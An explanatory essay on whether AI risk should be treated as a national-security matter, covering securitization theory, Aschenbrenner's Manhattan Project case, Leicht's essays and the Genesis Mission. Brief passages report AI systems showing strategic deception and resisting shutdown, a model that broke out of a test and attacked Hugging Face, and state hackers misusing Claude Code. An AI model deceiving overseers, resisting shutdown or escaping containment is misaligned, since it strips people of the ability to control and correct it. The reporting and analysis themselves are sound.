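# Treating AI risk as a national-security matter: the case for it and the critiques

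## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a security matter?

Treating AI risk as a national-security matter means handling the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to the state, using the tools governments keep for such threats: intelligence agencies, classified work, defence money and export controls, which ban or require a licence for sales of goods and technology to foreign parties. Since about 2023, part of the AI safety movement has asked governments to do this. Ethics researchers, civil-liberties lawyers and some safety advocates oppose it because they expect it to strengthen surveillance and secrecy, intensify a race with China and shield technology firms from regulation. Much of the dispute is about what happens to a problem once people in authority call it a security problem, and international relations scholars have had a theory about that since the 1990s.

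Many of the people in the dispute come from two communities. One is the AI safety community, made up of researchers and advocates whose chief concern is severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control of AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a forum essay written largely for that community, lists some of the community's products. They include technical standards, evaluations of AI models, international reports and "responsible scaling" policies, in which a company promises stricter precautions as its models grow more capable. Some members already had influence in 2024. Deogin mentions Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

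The AI ethics community is mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated power in AI that organisations already use, such as face recognition that leads police to the wrong person or software that sets the pace of warehouse work. Police forces and intelligence agencies use some of the systems it studies, so many in this community find it odd to ask these institutions for protection. The two communities overlap, and many people worry about both sets of problems.

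### Securitization in five parts

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They used "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Their approach is called the "Copenhagen School" because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute.

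The definition has five parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains with quotations from the book. A securitizing actor, usually a minister, a government or another influential member of an elite, declares that an existential threat endangers a referent object. The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection, most often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or a single species. An audience, which may be the public or other elites, must accept the claim, and its acceptance legitimates emergency measures that ordinary procedure would have ruled out. Until the audience accepts the claim, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

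This draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something in the world, as "I do" does at a wedding. Wæver had already applied the idea to the state in a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. An official who uses the word "security" about some development claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Because power holders can always use the label to gain control of an issue, Wæver preferred "less security, more politics".

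We can look for the five parts in a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. Signed by prominent AI researchers and company heads, it begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The actors are the signatories, whose authority rests mainly on their expertise. The threat is extinction. The referent object is humanity, since the statement mentions no nation. The statement doesn't name its audience, but only governments, with the support of their publics, can set a "global priority". It requests no emergency measures, though the comparison with nuclear war suggests them.

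In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report how they trained them and how the models performed in tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that such duties are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The order therefore fits within normal politics, whatever part the 2023 sentence played in bringing it about. They think a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability would probably need a securitization first. By that standard, the sentence was a securitizing move, but the reporting rule that came five months later was not the emergency measure that would have completed it.

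Scholars find the audience the hardest part of the theory to use. The 1998 book requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, objects that nobody has explained how to recognise resonance in practice. There may also be several audiences that disagree. The survey cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair lacked public support but got Parliament's formal agreement, which was what he needed. Floyd, another securitization scholar, drops the approving audience. By her test, a securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, that actor or someone under the actor's instructions changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by the threat. This test is easier to check, and it also means that a petition from scientists cannot securitize anything by itself. Scientists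 cannot give a government orders, so an official has to take up their claim and act on it.

Didier Bigo and others, sometimes grouped as the "Paris School", look for security in the daily practice of agencies. In their account, police officers, border guards and intelligence officers make an issue a security issue. These professionals share databases, habits and a claim to know more about danger than outsiders do. Their field tends to take over neighbouring ones. Migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking became a single "security continuum" because the same professionals came to deal with all of them. None of this needs a declared emergency. The survey also describes Basaran's finding that ordinary laws set up the airport waiting zones that look like exceptions to the law. For AI, this view shifts attention from what presidents and scientists declare to which agency tests the models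 and under what rules of secrecy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, for example, that the US Department of Homeland Security is becoming more involved through its offices for cybersecurity and for weapons of mass destruction.

### Real threats, managed risks and ordinary rules

In securitization theory, a threat can be both securitized and real. Deogin gives a hypothetical example in which country A builds a coal plant near the border, and its smoke kills ten citizens of country B every year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. If A instead fires a missile that kills five, B might consider bombing the launch site. The deaths are real in both cases, but the act that kills fewer people is the one that could prompt a military response. Critical Legal Thinking makes the same point with traffic accidents, which kill far more people in a year than terrorist attacks do but have never led a government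 to suspend civil rights.

Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question from whether treating it as an emergency would make that catastrophe less likely. Deogin's position on national securitization is roughly yes to the first and no to the second. Others could answer yes to both, as some critics of the Copenhagen School do about climate change, which they consider dire enough to need securitizing.

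Emergency treatment is also just one of the alternatives to doing nothing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a three-way distinction from research by Mark Rhinard and colleagues on how countries prepare for climate change.

| | How people describe the issue | What policy aims at | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitization | Direct harm to something that must survive | Defence against an outside threat | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
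| Risk-based securitization | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precautions and safety margins |
| Normal politics | Something that governments can measure and adjust | The most benefit overall | Trade-offs against other goods |

The middle row does not fit the 1998 definition well, because it does not require anyone to claim an emergency. The political scientist Olaf Corry called it "riskification". It differs from the top row mostly in how long it lasts and in having no enemy. A state can deter or defeat whoever is behind a threat, after which the emergency is supposed to end, whereas a risk has to be managed indefinitely. It differs from the bottom row because it gives precaution a special weight that an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would not.

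Both kinds of securitization have drawbacks. Threat language helps governments bypass regular decision-making and sustains a sense of crisis. The two authors add that risk language can spread a low, permanent unease through public and private life until insecurity seems normal.

### The nation or humanity

In national securitization, the thing to be protected (the "referent object") is the nation, and the threat is usually a rival state. The Copenhagen School long held that most securitization happens at about this level, because states easily cast each other as threats, while appeals on behalf of the whole world struggle to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) describes securitization above that level. In a macrosecuritization, one large threat gathers many smaller securitizations under it, and the referent object can be a civilisation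 or an ideology, such as "the West" or socialism. When the referent object is all of humanity, the term is humanity macrosecuritization, and the usual remedy is mutual restraint. Nathan Sears has since studied why humanity macrosecuritization so often fails.

The Center for AI Safety's sentence is of this type. The standard example of the national type is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an investment firm. Deogin, a critic of the essay, counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". The word "existential" occurs seven times. Three of these are in the phrase "existential race" with China, and only one, on Deogin's reading, is clearly about AI endangering humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, but the essay also states explicitly that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States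 must win". Deogin grants that Aschenbrenner means to protect the free world and, through it, everyone else, but objects that in practice this looks the same as protecting one country.

### What twenty-five statements can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which of these languages Americans use about AI. Their study, published in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, covers twenty-five texts from three groups: US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and influential individual experts, and the press, chiefly CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", drawing the first codes from theory and adding others after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

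Some of the vocabularies rarely appear together. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" eighteen times and with "regulation" once, while "catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" nineteen times and never with "militarization". Within government, the language varied by author. In Biden's executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. Two of the texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, fell under normal politics.

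The scientific organisations mostly spoke for humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings that issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, did so in the language of risk. The authors class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based, which is debatable. It refers to "mitigating" a "risk", identifies no enemy and calls for no exceptional power. Only the word "extinction" and the mention of nuclear war support placing it in the top row of the table, and a single sentence is very little evidence for classifying it.

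Twenty-five texts that the researchers picked themselves are enough to establish that both kinds of language exist inside one government and to show what each looks like, but not to determine how common either is or why they differ. The researchers suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that the politics of the administration may too, since the threat-based documents come mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the second idea inconclusive. The commission's report fits both explanations equally well, because a national-security body wrote it during Trump's first term. The article gives no full list of the texts and no measure of whether a second coder would have marked them the same way, and none of the texts it names is from after 2024. The researchers also take a position, concluding that risk management is the better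 approach, and they work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research.

### Safety, security and national security

English has separate words for safety and security, while Chinese uses *ānquán* for both. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. So people speak of aviation safety when they worry about faulty engines and of airport security when they worry about attackers. National security is narrower still, and in Wæver's account it concerns the survival of the state as a sovereign unit.

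Suppose an AI system runs part of an electricity grid. If it mispredicts demand and blacks out a city, that is a safety failure. If a criminal gang breaks into it and demands a ransom, that is a security failure. If a rival state breaks into it to coerce the government, that is a matter of national security. The same engineers may have to prevent all three, but different officials will take charge afterwards, with different powers and rules on what the public may know.

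The distinction matters because the security field developed around contests between wills, as Wæver says in discussing the environment. He writes that pollution is no less serious for being unintended, but it falls outside such contests. So do many of the accidents that worry the AI safety community, and much of what AI ethics researchers study, such as unintentionally biased hiring systems. An institution that looks for perpetrators can miss both. The Center for AI Policy compares focusing only on misuse to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

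Loss of control is hard to classify. The same comment notes that AI systems have already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. By the usual rule this is a safety problem, because nobody is attacking, but the people responsible for the system have to plan against it much as they would against an opponent.

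## Why did some safety advocates turn to national-security institutions?

Some AI safety advocates turned to national-security institutions for things that companies and universities could not supply: protection from foreign spies, access to secret weapons knowledge, legal power over developers, and support from politicians who dislike regulation. The move began several years before ChatGPT. At first it mostly concerned where a few people worked and who paid for their research.

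### From a defence bill to a bomb laboratory

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence authorization act, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners mainly warned that the United States could lose its technological lead to China, but they also gave a chapter to testing and reliability, because armies need systems whose behaviour they can predict. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction and had later run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

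Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in January 2019, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a leading funder of AI safety research. The centre's staff wrote about chips, Chinese policy and the supply of engineers in a form officials could use. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 and took over RAND in July 2022. RAND had become known for advising the US Air Force on nuclear strategy, and under him it expanded its work on AI and engineered pandemics. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI.

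The order's reporting requirements rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. They applied to developers who used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Besides test results, these developers had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Safety advocates had wanted such disclosures for years, and the Act let the president require them without a vote in Congress. A later president could also end them without a vote, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

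The State Department paid $250,000 for a study by Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, published the study in March 2024 after speaking to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at the leading AI companies. They described two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it, and argued that competition between developers made both worse. They wrote that in the worst case, advanced AI could threaten humanity with extinction.

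The Harrises proposed remedies that went well beyond reporting. They wanted Congress to create a new AI agency and make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit might be just above what the leading models at the time had used. Below it, developers of powerful models would still need the agency's permission. The Harrises also wanted officials to consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty, and tighter controls on chips.

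The study carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress has enacted no such licensing system. The study is limited evidence about the danger itself, because interviews with people who agreed to talk, many of them anonymously, can show that some insiders were frightened but not how many. It is more useful for showing what safety advocates wanted from national-security institutions. A department concerned with foreign threats paid for the study, and the Harrises used it to ask for a domestic regulator.

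AI companies were also forming ties with national-security institutions. In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing one of Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. Two months later, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency until that February, to its board and the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI said the appointment would help it better protect its systems. Edward Snowden, who had exposed the agency's mass surveillance, called the appointment a betrayal of the public.

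### What the advocates hoped to gain

The argument about theft starts from the imbalance between AI companies and foreign intelligence services. Even a company with good engineers faces a service that can threaten an employee's family, tamper with equipment before delivery and keep trying for years. The company can't lawfully spy on that service to learn its plans. Thieves who get a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Anyone who believes a future model could help kill millions of people would then see little value in a developer's careful release policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, concluded in a June 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Control Plane*, that "at the very least, intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs."

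The most detailed support for this came from RAND in 2024, when Sella Nevo and colleagues catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of protection, the highest of which should stop most attempts by the most capable states. They thought that developers could not yet reach that level and would probably need the national-security community's help to do so. Anthropic concedes much of the problem in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns investors that states might gain access to its models and other data from outside or through insiders, who could take jobs under false identities. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the prospectus also describes a real operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated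 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025. The operation is evidence of a state's interest and skill, but not of stolen weights, because the hackers were misusing a product.

Even critics of the security framing tend to accept the concern about theft. In August 2024 the magazine Palladium attacked the AI companies' talk about China, but still described model weights and the infrastructure for running them as the main American advantage and the primary security concern. The evidence supports government help with vetting, warnings and defence, but putting agencies in charge would need further justification. Their own security record is mixed. In 2015 the US government admitted that intruders had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

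A narrower and stronger reason is that some of the information needed to test AI models is secret. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company that wants to know whether its model can help someone build a nuclear bomb therefore needs a tester who is allowed to know the right answers. Even the test questions could reveal secret information if published.

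Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best evidence that such cooperation can produce something usable. The agency gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters is dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that screens conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy in early tests. Most of the test conversations were artificial, and the results were reported by the two parties that built the tool, so the figure is weak evidence that it would catch a determined user. Still, an outside laboratory could not have drawn up the list. The argument for cooperation is weaker in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published journals and many of the experts hold no clearance.

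Advocates also point to security agencies' money, legal powers and experience in planning for unlikely disasters. The US defence budget is above $800 billion a year, while Open Philanthropy's grant to the Georgetown centre, large by the standards of the field, was $55 million over five years. Security agencies have legal powers that a standards body lacks, as the use of the Defense Production Act showed. Paying for protection against events that may never happen is also part of their job, whereas a company that spends heavily on a one-in-a-thousand disaster loses ground to competitors that don't.

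There is better evidence for the value of national-security institutions' powers than for the value of their habits, such as rehearsing for disasters. In a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, federal agencies rehearsed an influenza pandemic that began in China and found shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. The agencies were still unprepared when Covid-19 arrived the next year, and both problems recurred.

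The remaining reason is political. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, so a provision that counts as defence can be added to a bill that regularly passes, an option most technology bills lack. It also has a better chance of winning Republican support. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a March 2025 essay mostly critical of the turn to national security, Anton Leicht expected Republicans to have very little interest in regulating a commercial technology, but perhaps much more in making a strategic one safe and reliable.

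Events in 2026 partly fit that expectation. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and a column in Mint, an Indian financial newspaper, quoted Connor Leahy, a campaigner against advanced AI, as saying that "the whole world changed in D.C." But that change came from a demonstrated capability, and it is hard to say how much the years of security language contributed. Other arguments also win votes. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after a campaign that relied heavily on arguments about protecting children and artists.

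### Tegmark's case against an "entente"

The best-known opponent of the turn to national-security institutions in the safety community is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended an "entente" strategy. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips, use that lead to achieve military superiority, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. Tegmark responded within days in an essay, "The Hopium Wars".

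In his objection, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which everyone loses as soon as anyone reaches the goal. He considers the race to build AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control such a system and developers are progressing faster toward building one than toward controlling it. If he is right, it makes no difference whether a democracy builds one first.

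Tegmark's alternative still relies on governments. He wants each country to set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and to permit "tool AI", which does useful work under human control. The United States would do this to protect itself from its own companies, and China would do it because the Communist Party does not want to lose control to a machine. Once both had standards, they would share an interest in getting other countries to adopt them.

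Tegmark and Amodei both expect AI to be enormously powerful, and both want the state involved. They disagree about whether a reliable method of controlling it will be ready in time. If the method exists when the leading coalition needs it, the race is an arms race and a lead has value. Amodei's plan depends on having that method in time, and he can offer reasons for hope but no demonstration. Tegmark's plan requires two governments to hold back powerful systems at home while each suspects the other of cheating. His appeal to self-interest helps only if officials in both governments come to share his view of the danger.

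### Leicht's prophecy, and what he made of it later

Leicht's 2025 essay is about the prior question of whether control over AI should shift from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security world. He complained that people in AI policy had stopped asking this and were asking only how the shift should happen. He calls any such shift "securitisation", a usage that is broader than the Copenhagen School's definition and doesn't require a declared emergency.

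Leicht first argued that AI was not yet coming under military control. As far as anyone could tell, the Pentagon had hired no major AI researchers and bought no large stock of chips. When Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about its civilian effects, although he could easily have promoted its military value. Private investors were already paying for the research, competition pushed the companies to keep advancing, and the "tech right" in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out. Leicht also noted that phones, computers and the internet all became strategically vital without coming under military control.

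Leicht found that most people who predicted a national-security takeover stood to gain from the prediction. Start-ups would struggle to displace an established AI company with security clearances, and a defence contractor could rely on government work for years. Safety advocates wanted a message that the new administration would listen to. Other people then rewrote their proposals in security terms to fit the framework they expected, and the money and drafting time that followed made the forecast more likely to come true. Britain had renamed its safety institute a month before Leicht mocked the rush to make such changes.

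He argues for caution by appealing to the advocates' own concerns. Officials can dismiss outside experts who haven't seen the secret evidence, and can shield decisions from public scrutiny. Contracts, budgets and secrecy rules are hard to undo. Other countries may feel shut out of a technology they need, which could provoke the conflict the policy was meant to prevent. The commercial system that gave the United States its lead could also suffer, and a race between armed forces would make careful work harder.

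Leicht proposed a plausible mechanism but did not measure it. He identified who would benefit from the prediction but did not trace a particular policy back to it. He also admitted that an external shock could remove the obstacles.

By August 2026, Leicht thought it had. In *Locked Down*, he calls his new position "optimistic fatalism", and the fatalistic part is that "this will happen". He cites an OpenAI model that, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also cites Anthropic systems that could undermine critical infrastructure. The administration was considering restricting openly published models and moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. Anthropic had to repeatedly explain to officials how its classifiers worked before it could release Fable 5, which Leicht considers relatively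 harmless.

He expects such demands to grow because companies can honestly answer only in probabilities. A company can say that a theft would take time, or that few users will get past the safeguards, but an intelligence official will not find that good enough. He now thinks the barriers he listed in 2025 are weaker. AI depends on a few large data centres and on investors who can be scared off, so the companies will accept a good deal of control to stay in business. Governments could also use the best models to monitor everyone else's.

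He still fears concentrated power, but he now proposes a different remedy. In 2025 he hoped that free-market Republicans, isolationists and safety advocates would unite to keep AI commercial for longer. In 2026 he wants to divide the power that the state is going to take, between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside parties.

Leicht's own later account attributes the outcome mostly to events rather than to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Earlier talk of AI as a security matter did not make a model attack Hugging Face, but it may have influenced who took charge afterwards. Leicht describes an administration that has no relevant law to rely on and simply tells developers it wants to be involved. Developers go along, partly because they worry about what it would do otherwise and partly because their own products alarm them. Years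 of hearing AI described as a security matter would make that arrangement seem natural to both sides, though we can't know how 2026 would have gone without them.

### Counting words in Anthropic's prospectus

The Mint columnist counted 22 mentions of national security in Anthropic's prospectus and three of "existential risks to humanity". The count is a rough measure of how far the language has moved at a company founded by safety-minded researchers.

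Quotations from the filing support part of this. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that badly safeguarded AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi, who read the document closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and complained that the company was playing down the danger. Neither source confirms the totals, which also depend on the version of the filing. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), amended the filing on 2 November. The columnist does not specify which version the count covers.

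The columnist's comparison is lopsided because "national security" is a stock term that can appear in any passage about export rules or government customers, while "existential risks to humanity" is an exact phrase, so counting it misses every other description of the same worry. Anthropic's prospectus spends 93 pages on 88 risk factors. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) quotes the first, which is that the company's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. That is the safety community's central concern, but it would not add to either of the columnist's totals.

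## Should advanced AI be built by a new Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The army ran it, and scientists and industrial companies did most of the work under contract. In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI in a similar way, and argued that it should. By the end of 2025 a congressional commission had recommended such a project, and President Trump had launched a research programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project.

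The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and the next stage, superintelligence, which would far outdo them.

### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner's (2024) first premise is that AI is progressing fast. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. At those rates, effective computing power grows tenfold in a year and 10,000-fold in four. He compared the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student, and he thought another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

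In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement. He imagines perhaps 100 million automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He concedes that they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so a million times more research effort wouldn't bring a million times more progress. But his argument requires only a tenfold gain, which he thinks the automated researchers could achieve by planning experiments better and writing code with fewer bugs. The objection he finds most compelling comes from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers don't contribute more to the leading labs' progress if extra effort is so valuable.

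In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would decide wars. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the country ahead might find and destroy those weapons first.

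China could compete by building its own systems or by stealing American ones. In a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Aschenbrenner expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips do. Theft would be quicker, and the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* identifies two targets: model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let a developer get more from the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that the secrets are as useful as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He cites a case in which prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying AI code into a note-taking app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to his own account. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind the State Department study, went further, claiming in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025)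 that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead also matters for safety. If a new system looked unreliable, the United States could stop for six months if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He rejects a treaty as the alternative because either side could secretly break it and gain a permanent advantage within months.

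Finally, he argues that companies can neither protect such systems nor be trusted to command them. A security expert told him that even after a private crash effort to secure the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made doing so its top priority. A chief executive with superintelligence might even be able to overthrow the government. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he therefore envisions a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site by 2027 or 2028, while the leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. Aschenbrenner says this need not mean nationalisation, and compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

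Aschenbrenner writes that security alone makes the project necessary, but the risk of theft doesn't justify going that far. The government already protects secrets at private defence contractors through vetting, inspections and criminal law, and it could do the same at AI companies without merging them. He notes that a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to its competitors, but a legal duty on all of them would remove that disadvantage. In 2025, War on the Rocks published an argument for serious security measures at the labs, against people who would rely on export controls and the companies' own incentives.

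The argument for a new Manhattan Project depends on the premise that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage. If a lead of a few months could let a country disarm a nuclear power, the theft of a model's weights would be a national disaster, a treaty would be very hard to keep, and no company should hold the system. Without that advantage, stolen weights would still be a serious loss, like stolen plans for a fighter aircraft, but most of the reasons for a single urgent project would disappear.

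This is also the premise with the least evidence. By 1991 the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. A superintelligence would start with designs, and it takes time to build factories and test weapons. Aschenbrenner admits there would be such delays, but suggests that superhuman hacking might be enough by itself. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online reply to him, raises the possibility that AGI will be an ingredient in thousands of products, in which case governments could keep their own weapons secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies the intelligence.

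Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, that the project will come whether or not people want it. But he also recommends it, calling it the only sane option and saying it would be better to start early. He predicted Washington's mood fairly well but has so far done badly at predicting how the work would be organised. He guessed that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, would alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027, and the attack on Hugging Face had some of that effect. Officials have since demanded more say over private companies' models, but they haven't merged the companies.

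### From the essay to the Genesis Mission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* brought the idea into official policy advice in November 2024. All twelve commissioners approved the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but named no sum. They also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of all others. They defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

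The recommendation calls for a race to AGI but leaves out Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to make AI safer. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), a reporter asked about the danger that humans could lose control. Commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He did not say whether anyone could control AGI.

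Trump used the same comparison a year later. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025), published in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It does not mention AGI. It directs the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, train models for particular sciences, and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. Much of the work depends on funding from Congress.

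In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The twelve larger awards that followed in October include a simulation of a fusion device, a search for better ways to extract rare earths, and an automated assistant for a facility that produces rare isotopes. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes this work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but it consists of AI tools for laboratories.

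The money is also on a different scale. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion by November 2026, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would limit Genesis-related work in three offices to about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says funding limits what it can do. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he has disputed claims that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

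Aschenbrenner estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats this estimate. The agencies have committed about a twentieth of that annual amount to Genesis in total, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions. Genesis also lacks the organisation he described, because its director doesn't command the leading AI developers. They continue to build their own models and lend some of them to the mission.

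### Would rivals let the project finish?

Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that countries falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres while they still could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made that incentive the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with defence contracts, at the time.

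"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that China would see an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If the Americans kept control of the system, they could dominate China, and if they lost control, China could suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore try to stop the bid. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese bid. Since both governments can foresee this, neither should make an all-out attempt.

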